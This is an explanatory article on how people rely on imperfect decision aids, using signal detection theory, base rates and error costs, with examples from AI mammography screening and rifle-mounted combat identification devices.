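# Reliance on imperfect decision aids: false alarms, misses and risk in diagnosis and combat identification

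## What can a decision aid get wrong, and how is a person's response measured?

A decision aid is a system that classifies a situation and reports the result to a person, who makes the final decision. Examples include smoke detectors, engine warnings in a cockpit, alarms in a chemical plant and software that looks for tumors in X-ray images. All of them are sometimes wrong, so the person has to choose each time whether to act on the result, disregard it or look at the evidence behind it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined this choice in laboratories, simulators and hospitals. Many of them describe the aid using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how any observer, human or machine, tells a signal from background noise.

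Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women through the German breast cancer screening program, where radiologists could choose to read the images with software called Vara MG. The software tags the least suspicious images as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist finds nothing on a first look at images the software has classed as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspect region marked, and the radiologist accepts or rejects the suggestion.

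In the late 1990s the US military was developing a rifle-mounted interrogator for infantry soldiers that returns "friend" or "unknown" when aimed at a figure. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Combat ID Dismounted Soldier*, this result was meant to complement ordinary identification, not to be the sole ground for opening fire. The device has no "enemy" result, and an "unknown" may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose equipment has failed.

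### Hits, misses and the threshold between them

McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* explains the possible outcomes with a radiologist who searches a CT scan for a tumor. When there is a tumor, a "yes" is a hit and a "no" is a miss. When there is none, a "yes" is a false alarm and a "no" is a correct rejection. An aid's responses can be classified the same way once someone has decided what counts as the target. If the interrogator's target is the enemy, "unknown" counts as a "yes", so answering "unknown" to a friend is a false alarm and answering "friend" to an enemy is a miss. The aid and the person are scored separately. If the software reports a tumor that isn't there and the radiologist rejects the alert, the software has made a false alarm and the radiologist has made a correct rejection.

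Two proportions summarize such a tally. The hit rate, H, is the share of targets that the observer signals, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-targets that the observer signals by mistake. Signal detection theory assumes that every case yields some amount of evidence and that targets yield more of it on average, but that the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If the distributions are equally wide, it follows directly from the two rates, by a formula that University of Birmingham notes on the theory also give:

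d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

An observer also needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. This threshold is the criterion, or response bias, and Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, compute it as

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero is neutral, a negative c means that the observer signals readily, and a positive c means that the observer holds back. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes how to calculate such quantities for several kinds of task. An aid with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If its developer lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation, the aid catches 96% of targets but gives false alarms on 22% of non-targets. If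 the developer raises the threshold by the same amount, the rates fall to 78% and 4%. The aid distinguishes targets from non-targets equally well at all three thresholds, but the lower one makes it more prone to false alarms and the higher one makes it more prone to misses.

The right setting can differ from place to place. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), a British study, the developer used 10,000 cases from each of two screening centers to pick the threshold that suited the local recall rate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated a Google system on past mammograms and then ran it at 12 sites, where the incoming images differed enough that the threshold needed recalibration.

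Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false-alarm rate "specificity". The Google system had a sensitivity of 0.541 and a specificity of 0.943 on the past mammograms, compared with 0.437 and 0.952 for the first human reader. Assuming equally wide distributions, these figures give a d′ of about 1.7 for the software and 1.5 for the reader, with criteria of about 0.74 and 0.91. So the software caught more cancers partly because it discriminated better and partly because it needed slightly less evidence to signal one, two causes that the hit rates alone would not separate.

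### Reliability and the base rate

Reliability is the share of all the aid's verdicts that are correct. It depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, p, which is how often the target is present among all cases:

Reliability = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

The person who has just received a verdict needs a different number. After a signal, the relevant figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that a target is present. After no signal, it is the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that none is. Bayes' theorem gives both:

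PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

Suppose the aid with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate classifies two sets of 10,000 cases. Half of the cases in the first set are targets, compared with one in a hundred in the second.

| | Half are targets | One in a hundred is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 4,500 | 90 |
| Misses | 500 | 10 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 |
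| Correct rejections | 4,500 | 8,910 |
| Reliability | 90% | 90% |
| PPV | 90% | 8.3% |
| NPV | 90% | 99.9% |

The aid is 90% reliable in both settings, and would be at any base rate, because it correctly classifies 90% of targets and 90% of non-targets. But where targets are rare, eleven of every twelve signals are false, because the 100 targets yield only 90 hits while the 9,900 non-targets yield 990 false alarms. For half the signals to be true, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9% without losing any hits. High reliability is also easy to achieve at a low base rate. If one case in a hundred is a target, a device that never signals is 99% reliable.

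Screening has base rates like these. Radiologists in the German program found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women, a rate at which the aid in the table would have a PPV of about 5%. Vara MG's alert has a far stricter threshold and triggered on 1.5% of examinations in the group where radiologists used the software. Even so, only 204 of the 2,233 alerts that radiologists saw (9%) ended in a confirmed cancer. This is not quite the alert's PPV, because radiologists saw the alert only on images they had already judged unsuspicious, which leaves out the more obvious cancers, and because the 204 exclude any cancers behind alerts they rejected. Of the 154,891 examinations that the software tagged as normal in the same group, 20 led to a cancer diagnosis, about one in 7,700, though this count also covers only cancers that the screening found.

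### Compliance, reliance and trust

Because PPV and NPV can differ so much, it makes sense to treat a person's response to a signal separately from the response to its absence. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students classify items in a simulated production task using a two-state warning indicator. The results suggested to him that trust in a warning system has two dimensions. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting as if a target is present because the aid signaled one, from reliance in a narrow sense, which is acting as if no target is present because the aid signaled none. For example, a radiologist complies by accepting an alert and relies by passing over an image because it is tagged "normal". In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on the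 PPV and narrow reliance only on the NPV, although people in experiments do not always keep the two separate.

The word "reliance" is ambiguous because most writers also use it for the overall extent to which a person's decisions follow an aid. "Dependence" is a clearer name for that broad sense. Some papers give "reliance" and "compliance" entirely different meanings. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, define reliance as the share of time a pilot leaves the automation switched on, and compliance as switching it on when prompted.

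Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is following an aid when one should not, from disuse, which is failing to follow it when one should. They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, which they said often arose because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each failure. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

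In these definitions, whether a person "should" have followed an aid can be judged by the outcome of each decision or by the person's overall policy. A person with no other information who follows every signal from an aid with a PPV of 90% will be wrong one time in ten, but following is still the right policy if both kinds of error are equally harmful. A researcher who labels every harmful case of following as misuse would count those errors as misuse, while one who asks whether the person followed too often would not.

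Trust is distinct from dependence, which is behavior. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, an expectation that the aid will help one reach one's goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". People tend to depend on automation they trust, but an operator may trust an aid and have no time to engage it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Ranes and colleagues tested the link with 17 military aviators, who completed four trials in a simulated multitasking environment with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. In questionnaires, neither the aviators' general propensity to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how they used it. A study of 17 people could easily have missed a modest relationship, but the result is a reason not to treat trust ratings as a measure of dependence.

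### Measuring dependence

The simplest behavioral measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the aid's output. A high rate doesn't necessarily show reliance, because an accurate person and an accurate aid can agree often even if the person ignores the aid. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no task and their errors are independent. They will still agree on 82% of cases, because both will be right in 81% and both wrong in 1%.

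Experimenters can measure an aid's influence more directly if they ask people for an answer before showing them the aid's verdict. They can then calculate the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that the corresponding measure for numerical estimates is the weight of advice, which is how far people move toward the advised value, from 0 for no movement to 1 for complete adoption. The German screening alerts also appear after a first reading, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 they saw, a switch fraction of 48%. This fraction does not show whether they accepted too many or too few. Only 541 of the accepted alerts led to a recall for further tests, and the figures do not show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts had correctly flagged a cancer. The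 method does not suit a soldier aiming at a figure, who has no time to record a first answer, and committing to an answer may itself make people less willing to change it.

Researchers who want to know whether people depend on an aid appropriately usually separate the cases in which the aid is right from those in which it is wrong. They count following wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. But a person may give the same wrong answer as the aid for reasons of their own, perhaps because the image is hard for both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a newer pair of measures meant to deal with this, which it credits to Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switched to the aid's answer when they were wrong at first and the aid was right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person kept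 their own answer when they were right at first and the aid was wrong. These measures require more data because each uses only some of the cases. If a person is right on 80 of 100 cases and the aid on 90, with unrelated errors, only about 18 cases count toward the first measure and 8 toward the second.

Signal detection theory offers a way to measure compliance and narrow reliance without asking for a first answer. Wiczorek and colleagues had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, in some blocks alone and in others after a red or green cue. They computed the students' criterion separately for each condition and took the differences:

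Compliance = c(no aid) − c(signal)

Reliance = c(no signal) − c(no aid)

For example, a student working alone might have a 70% hit rate and a 30% false-alarm rate, which gives a criterion (c) of 0. After a red cue the rates rise to 90% and 60%, and after a green cue they fall to 40% and 10%. The student's d′ stays close to 1, but the criterion moves to −0.77 after red and +0.77 after green, so compliance and reliance are both 0.77. If the cue had no influence, both would be zero.

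This measure needs many trials of each kind. When targets are rare, few of them follow a "no target" verdict, so the hit rate after that verdict may be exactly 0% or 100%, which has no finite z. The unaided baseline can also drift with practice. In the two groups with the weaker cues, the students' unaided d′ rose from 0.98 in the first block to 1.41 in the third. Judging whether a criterion shift was large enough also requires a calculated optimum. Douer and Meyer (2019) used one in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, in an experiment where students judged whether rectangles came from a longer or a shorter population. Students with poor sensitivity of their own (d′ = 1) and a good aid (d′ = 2.3) moved their cutoff by 2.0 standard deviations between the aid's two verdicts, while the best use of the aid required a shift of 3.9.

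Response times are hard to interpret. In the German study, the median reading time was 16 seconds for images tagged as normal, 30 seconds for unclassified images and 99 seconds for images with an alert. The normal tag may have made radiologists quicker, but images that the software classifies as clearly normal are probably quick to read without it, and the study could not time radiologists who worked without the software for comparison. Alerts are designed to prompt a second look, which adds time.

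None of these measures shows whether the person looked at the raw data before following the aid. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, recorded this directly. Their 41 participants steered a cursor on one display and had to switch to another to check surveillance photos for a threat. They defined blind compliance as the probability that a participant who gets an alert reports a threat without checking, and blind reliance as the probability that a participant who gets no alert neither reports nor checks. Averages of such rates can mislead. Mean blind compliance was 0.54 in the last quarter of the session, but hardly any participants were near that average. About 15 almost always followed alerts without checking, and about as many almost never did. Even a recorded check does not prove that the person considered what was on the display.

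Researchers have not settled on a common set of these measures. Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for experiments on AI-assisted decisions that used behavioral data to judge whether people depended on the AI appropriately, and kept 22 of 729 results. Thirteen of the studies measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance; ten used relative AI reliance, eight the agreement rate and eight the switch fraction. The definitions also conflict. If a person is wrong at first, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, the traditional definition counts this as over-reliance, but the relative measures leave the case out because the advice changed nothing. A group of people could therefore look heavily over-reliant in one paper and unremarkable in another on identical data. The field is probably more divided than the 22 studies, since Raees and Papangelis excluded experiments that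 measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants gave a first answer before they received the advice, and 20 studies relied on novices, so the figures may not apply to a radiologist or a soldier who gets the verdict and the evidence at the same moment.

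## How much should a person rely on an imperfect aid when the two errors cost different amounts?

Where one case in a hundred is a target, an aid with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a PPV of only 8.3%, but it can still be right to act on every one of its signals. That depends on what the two errors cost. Let p be the probability that a target is present, C_FA the cost of acting when there is no target, and C_miss the cost of not acting when there is one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, because it does harm only if the target is absent. Not acting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

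p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

Collecting the terms in p gives a threshold:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a person who knows only the aid's verdict should act on a signal with a PPV of 8.3%. If a miss is only 5 times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%, and the same person should ignore the same signal. Acting and not acting are equally good at a ratio of 11, because this aid gives eleven false alarms for every hit. When the aid gives no signal, the probability of a target is about 0.11%, so the person should act only if a miss is more than about 890 times as bad as a false alarm. The person should therefore follow the aid when the ratio is between 11 and about 890. Outside that range the aid is of no use, because the person should never act at lower ratios and always act at higher ones.

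Both costs are measured relative to the correct decision. C_miss is the cost of missing a target minus the cost of dealing with it correctly, so if late treatment of a cancer costs 100 units and early treatment costs 30, C_miss is 70. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the threshold for computer classifiers and points out that acting as if the less probable state were true can be the best decision. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

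If every signal has the same PPV and the person has no other information, the best policy is to obey all signals or none. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) contrast this with probability matching, in which people who hear that 80% of alarms are true follow about 80% of them. If the two errors cost the same, obeying every such alarm is better because it is right 80% of the time, whereas obeying a random 80% of them is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

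### Two criteria instead of one

Most users have information besides the aid's output. A radiologist sees the X-ray image, and a soldier sees the figure. Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model for this situation in 1985, and Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe it as the most common account of how people use a yes-or-no aid. In this model, the person judges the raw evidence after receiving the aid's output, using a lenient criterion if the aid gave a signal and a strict one if it did not.

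The ideal criteria follow from the cost threshold. The odds of a target are p / (1 − p), so a PPV of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The person's own evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such evidence occurs with a target than without one. In odds, the cost threshold is C_FA / C_miss. The person should therefore act when the likelihood ratio exceeds

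β = (C_FA / C_miss) × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the probability of a target given only the aid's verdict, which is the PPV after a signal and 1 − NPV after silence. If β is below 1, the person should act even when the evidence points somewhat against a target. When the two evidence distributions are equally wide, β corresponds to the criterion c = ln β / d′, where d′ is the person's own sensitivity.

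Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give an example in which the person and the aid both have a d′ of 1, targets are as common as non-targets, and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. The person's best criterion is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alert and +0.31 after silence. The gap between the two aided criteria, measured in ln β, depends only on the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, so changing the costs shifts both criteria equally. A person with a better aid should therefore comply more with its alerts and rely more on its silence, whereas a person facing costlier misses should comply more with alerts but rely less on silence.

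Suppose now that a person with a d′ of 1.5 works with an aid that has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. Half the cases are targets, the person's errors are independent of the aid's, and both errors cost the same. Alone, the person is right 77% of the time. After a signal the odds of a target are 9 to 1, so β is 1/9 and c is −1.46; after silence c is +1.46. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a 2025 experiment, gives the hit rate of the pair as

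H_pair = H_aid × Φ(d′/2 − c_signal) + (1 − H_aid) × Φ(d′/2 − c_silence)

where Φ turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. Replacing H_aid with F_aid and d′/2 with −d′/2 gives the false-alarm rate. The results are 91.2% and 8.8%, so the ideal combination is right about 91% of the time. The table shows the errors per 1,000 cases. The last column counts a false alarm as 1 unit and a miss as 5, to the nearest 5 units.

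| | Misses | False alarms | Correct | Cost if a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone, neutral criterion | 113 | 113 | 77% | 680 |
| Aid alone | 50 | 50 | 90% | 300 |
| Ideal pair for equal costs | 44 | 44 | 91% | 265 |
| Ideal pair if a miss costs 5 times as much | 18 | 105 | 88% | 195 |

With equal costs, the ideal user overrules the aid in 36 of the 1,000 cases and is right in 24 of them. They go along with 76 of the aid's 100 errors because their own evidence is rarely strong enough to outweigh odds of 9 to 1 that the aid is right. A person who moves their cutoff in the right direction, but only half as far as they should, is right 89% of the time and would do better to copy the aid, which is right 90% of the time. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, the students who had poor sensitivity and a good aid moved their cutoff only about half as far as they should have.

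When a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, the ideal user holds back after a signal only if their own evidence is at least 45 to 1 against a target. If the aid is silent, they act when their own evidence is at least 1.8 to 1 in favor of a target. Accuracy falls from 91% to 88%, but the total cost falls by a quarter, so accuracy alone would rank the better policy lower.

### How much can the person add?

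Meyer and Kuchar calculated the greatest possible benefit of combining a person with a yes-or-no aid. For each pair of sensitivities, they varied the aid's threshold, gave the person the ideal criteria each time, and kept the highest combined d′. A simple formula comes close to their results:

d′_pair ≈ √(d′_person² + d′_aid² − 0.3 × d′_person × d′_aid)

An aid improves on what either it or the person could do alone, and the benefit is largest when the two are about equally good. If the person and the aid both have a d′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3, which raises accuracy from 69% to 74% when base rates and error costs are equal. If one is much better than the other, the weaker one adds almost nothing. A person with a d′ of 1 reaches 1.08 with an aid that has a d′ of 0.5, and 2.06 with an aid that has a d′ of 2.

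Part of the shortfall comes from reducing the aid's evidence to a yes or no. If the aid reported how strong its evidence was and the person weighted it ideally, the last term under the root would disappear. Two detectors, each with a d′ of 1, would then reach a combined d′ of 1.41, and the pair in the worked case would be right 93% of the time instead of 91%.

Bartlett and McCarley compare the ideal with cruder ways of combining two opinions. In the worked case, a person who settles disagreements by tossing a coin is right 84% of the time. Deferring to the aid at random, with a probability equal to its reliability, raises this to 89%, and always following the better of the two raises it to 90%. People using any of these rules would appear to change their criterion with the aid's verdict, because any tendency to agree with the aid produces such a change. A criterion shift is therefore good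 evidence that the aid influences people, but poor evidence that they weigh information as the model describes. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people performed most like the two least efficient rules. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found the largest shortfall with the most reliable aid.

A person can also rely on an aid to the right extent but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the aid. It splits the loss relative to an ideal user into "reliance loss", which comes from following the aid too often or too seldom, and "discrimination loss", which comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the worked example, the person's unaided answer differs from the aid's in 281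 of 1,000 cases, and the ideal user follows the aid in 87% of these. Someone who also follows it in 87% but picks the cases at random is right 88% of the time, compared with 91% for the ideal user. All of that loss is discrimination loss, so telling this person to trust the aid more or less would not address it.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much of the final action comes from the person:

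Responsibility = entropy(action, given the verdict) / entropy(action)

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. The ratio is 0 if the aid's verdict determines the action and 1 if knowing the verdict doesn't help predict the action. For the ideal user in the worked case it is 0.22. Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets and an operator who has the final say. The operator's share drops below 20% once the weapon's d′ is more than double the operator's, and it is close to zero once the weapon's d′ is more than triple. In the model it makes no difference whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator stops it, because the operator gets the same information. The model leaves out time pressure, which could matter a great deal in practice.

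Their conclusion that a person "in the loop" may have little influence follows from the arithmetic, but influence does not measure usefulness. An operator who ignored the weapon and tossed a coin would score 1, whereas the ideal user scores 0.22 and corrects 24 of the aid's errors in every 1,000 cases.

### What is a check worth?

Often a person can look at better evidence before deciding, though this takes time or effort. Suppose that a check always reveals the truth. Someone who would otherwise obey an alarm acts wrongly with probability 1 − p, where p is still the probability of a target after the verdict. The check prevents that error, so it is worth (1 − p) × C_FA. Someone who would otherwise obey silence or ignore an alarm misses a target with probability p, so the check is worth p × C_miss. If the person would otherwise make the best choice, the check is worth the smaller of these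 two amounts.

The next table gives these values for the aid at a base rate of 1%, in units of one false alarm.

| Cost of a miss | Best response to an alarm without checking | Value of checking an alarm | Value of checking silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ignore it | 0.42 | 0.006 |
| 20 | Obey it | 0.92 | 0.022 |
| 100 | Obey it | 0.92 | 0.11 |

Once a miss costs enough that the person obeys the alarm, a further increase in that cost does not make checking the alarm more valuable, because the person will act anyway and a check can only prevent a false alarm. The value of checking when the alarm is silent, however, keeps rising in proportion to the cost of a miss. If a check costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, every alarm in the table is worth checking, but silence is worth checking only when a miss costs more than about 89 times as much as a false alarm.

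Manzey and colleagues expected people to check alarms most often at a PPV of 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. A perfect check is worth most at that PPV if both errors cost the same. If the costs differ, it is worth most when the PPV equals the cost threshold, which is 4.8%, for example, when a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm.

Real checks are also imperfect. Suppose a second look exposes 80% of false alarms but wrongly dismisses 5% of true targets. At a PPV of 8.3%, with a miss costing 20 units, the second look saves 0.73 units by preventing false alarms and loses 0.08 through new misses, for a net value of 0.65. If a miss costs 100, the net value falls to 0.32, and if it costs more than about 176, it is better to obey the alarm without checking. A higher cost of missing a target can therefore be a reason to check less, if the check might lead the person to dismiss a true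 target.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, analyze a user who either accepts an aid's answer or sets it aside and solves the problem alone. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and solving takes effort worth λ. If the user is right with probability a when working alone, they should accept the answer whenever the aid's confidence is at least

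a − λ / (1 + L)

For a user who never errs, with λ = 0.5 and L = 1, the threshold is 75%. If L rises to 9, the threshold rises to 95%, so the user should solve more problems themselves. But the threshold can never exceed the user's own accuracy, a. A user who is right 77% of the time should accept an answer in which the aid has 90% confidence, however serious an error would be, because solving the problem alone would make an error more likely. This assumes that the aid's confidence is accurate and that the user discards the aid's answer when solving the problem. A user who combines the aid's answer with their own judgment could do better.

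### Where should the designer set the aid's threshold?

A designer whose aid acts alone can use the same formula for β, with the base rate as p. The table below applies it to an aid with a d′ of 2.56 that classifies 10,000 cases, 100 of them targets.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best criterion (c) | Hits | False alarms | PPV | Lowest PPV worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
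| 1 | 1.79 | 30 | 10 | 74% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.62 | 74 | 281 | 21% | 4.8% |
| 99 | 0 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 1% |

The aid with eleven false alarms for every hit has the ideal setting for a designer who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A low PPV can be acceptable in an aid that catches rare and serious events. In every row, the PPV is above the threshold for a user who weighs the two errors as the designer does, so such a user should obey the aid if they have no other information. A user who considers a miss only 5 times as bad should ignore every signal from the aid in the bottom row, although nothing is wrong with its sensitivity. Douer and Meyer's model shows the same effect in users who have their own evidence. Even when the aid is three times as sensitive as the user, the user's ideal share of responsibility rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if the user's criterion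 is very different from the aid's.

Better sensors help less than one might expect when events are very rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this point about collision warnings in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, and noted that drivers dislike false warnings. Suppose one close approach in 100,000 would end in a collision, and a system gives a warning for 99% of these and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Its d′ is an exceptional 5.4, but about 99 of every 100 warnings are false.

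The threshold that is best for the aid alone may also be wrong for the aid and its user together. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modeled an automatic monitor that alerts a human one, as in a cockpit or control room. They found that the usual practice of optimizing the automatic monitor's own detection and false-alarm rates does not give the best result for the pair. The two-criterion model shows one reason. If an ideal user with a d′ of 1.5 joins the aid in the middle row of the table, the best criterion for the aid falls from 0.62 to about 0.45, which gives 80 hits and 413 false alarms before the user intervenes. The lower criterion is better because the user will catch some of the false alarms but needs very strong evidence to detect a target when the aid is silent.

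In this example the adjustment lowers the total cost by less than 2%. Sorkin and Woods expected large gains because they also considered workload. A busy operator may not examine every alert properly, and extra false alarms then take attention from the true ones. Workload could therefore move the best threshold the other way, toward fewer alerts, so the designer needs to know how the operator responds before choosing a threshold.

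Bansal and colleagues extended the argument from setting the aid's threshold to training the aid. They assumed that the user discards low-confidence answers, so the aid's accuracy matters only for answers the user accepts. They trained classifiers to maximize the expected payoff of the user and aid together, with a simulated user who never erred. On artificial data designed to illustrate the idea, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 69% while the pair's average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.65, so the most accurate aid need not give the pair the highest payoff. On all four real datasets, which covered lending, criminal reoffending and hospital deaths, the actual payoff fell, even though the expected payoff calculated from the classifier's own confidence mostly rose.

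### When can an aid harm a sensible user?

If a user knows the aid's error rates and how its errors relate to their own, and can use it without effort, the aid cannot make their decisions worse on average, because they can always ignore it. Real users may lack this knowledge. Suppose someone trains with the aid on cases of which half are targets and learns, correctly, that its PPV is 90%. If the base rate at work is 1%, the odds of a target after a signal fall from 9:1 to 1:11. Elkan proved a general version of this correction, which holds if only the base rate has changed. A user who considers misses and false alarms equally bad but does not make the correction will obey every signal and make 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases. Without the aid, they could have made only 100 errors by assuming that there was never a target.

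Meyer and Kuchar show that misjudging the aid does the most damage when the person and the aid differ greatly in sensitivity. A person who gives a poor aid too much weight can do worse with it than without it, and one who gives an excellent aid too little weight can do worse than the aid alone. Giving a poor aid too little weight does almost no harm, because the aid would have added little.

The calculations also assume that, given whether a target is present, the person's errors are independent of the aid's. But fog can hide a vehicle from both a camera and a soldier. In the worked case with independent errors, when the person's unaided answer agrees with the aid's, they are right 97% of the time. If the person instead errs whenever the aid does, and in some other cases too, their shared answer is right only 89% of the time, and the aid is right whenever they disagree. Overruling it can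 then only do harm, and a second look at the same image may repeat the error instead of exposing it. Meyer and Kuchar therefore regard their estimates of the maximal benefit as probably too high. However, they also cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto suggesting that people may examine the evidence more carefully after an alert, which would raise the person's own d′ and could increase the benefit.

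Combining a person's judgment with an aid's can give poor results even when both state their confidence accurately. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider people and aids that give calibrated probabilities, meaning that a target is present in 90% of the cases to which they assign 90%. They proved that any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situation, be less accurate than the least accurate participant. The only exceptions are rules that always follow the same participant unless another is completely certain.

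| Person's probability | Aid's probability | Cases | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 |

The person and the aid are both calibrated, and each alone is right in 150 cases (75%). If they average their probabilities, they get a 65% chance of a target whenever they disagree and wrongly answer "target", so they are right in only 140 cases (70%). Going with whichever is more confident gives the same result. Someone who had learned from past cases that disagreement here means "no target" would be right in 160 (80%).

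The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show how often such situations arise. Peng and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid them. One is to collect data on how the person and the aid perform on the same cases, so that the rule can reflect when each is better. The other is to let either the person or the aid decide, and have the other correct only obvious errors. For this second approach, 95% confidence is not enough, because the cases where the two disagree may be the ones where that confidence is misplaced.

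## How does dependence change as an aid becomes more or less reliable?

Real users sometimes do worse with an aid than without one, even though an ideal user would gain at least a little from any aid that does better than chance. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 comparisons of aided and unaided performance from earlier experiments to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They found that the benefit grew linearly with reliability and crossed zero at 70%, so an aid that was right less often than that was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

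### Where the 70% figure comes from

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe Wickens and Dixon's method in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Wickens and Dixon included experiments in which participants could see all the raw data, worked both with and without an imperfect aid, and knew that the aid could be wrong. Each experiment also had to report enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability. A comparison scored +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored +2 or −2 because one aid was significantly better or worse than another that already differed from no aid. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a line to the scores. The reliability at which the line crossed zero had a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

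Schuler (2024) adds in a University of Michigan dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, that reliability explained 41% of the variation in the scores. Schuler reports 20 studies, while Rein and colleagues count 16.

A score based on statistical significance depends on the size of the experiment as well as the size of the effect. A large benefit in a small experiment may score 0, and a trivial one in a large experiment may score 1. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effect sizes, which express the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations (Cohen's d). They kept nine of the original studies and added three, for a total of 34 comparisons. Most of the studies they dropped had no unaided condition that matched the aided one. Their line was

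d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

This crosses zero at 65%, close to the earlier figure, but reliability explained only 24% of the variation, and the confidence interval for the crossing point ran from 39% to 72%. The interval should probably be even wider, because the calculation treated several comparisons from the same experiment as independent.

Nine of the 34 comparisons were negative, four of them significantly so, and all nine came from two studies by one research group that used similar simulated-flight tasks. The other ten studies found no harmful effects, so they cannot be used to estimate the reliability below which an aid does harm. The evidence that people generally do better with a more reliable aid is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular minimum reliability.

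### Why the crossover moves

We should expect different crossing points partly because people differ in how accurate they are without the aid. Suppose a person follows the aid in a fixed share of their disagreements with it, chosen at random. Their accuracy will then fall between their unaided accuracy and the aid's. A 70% reliable aid will help a person who is right 60% of the time alone and harm one who is right 80% of the time, whatever the share. If people combine judgments this crudely, the crossing point in an experiment mostly reflects how hard the task was for the participants.

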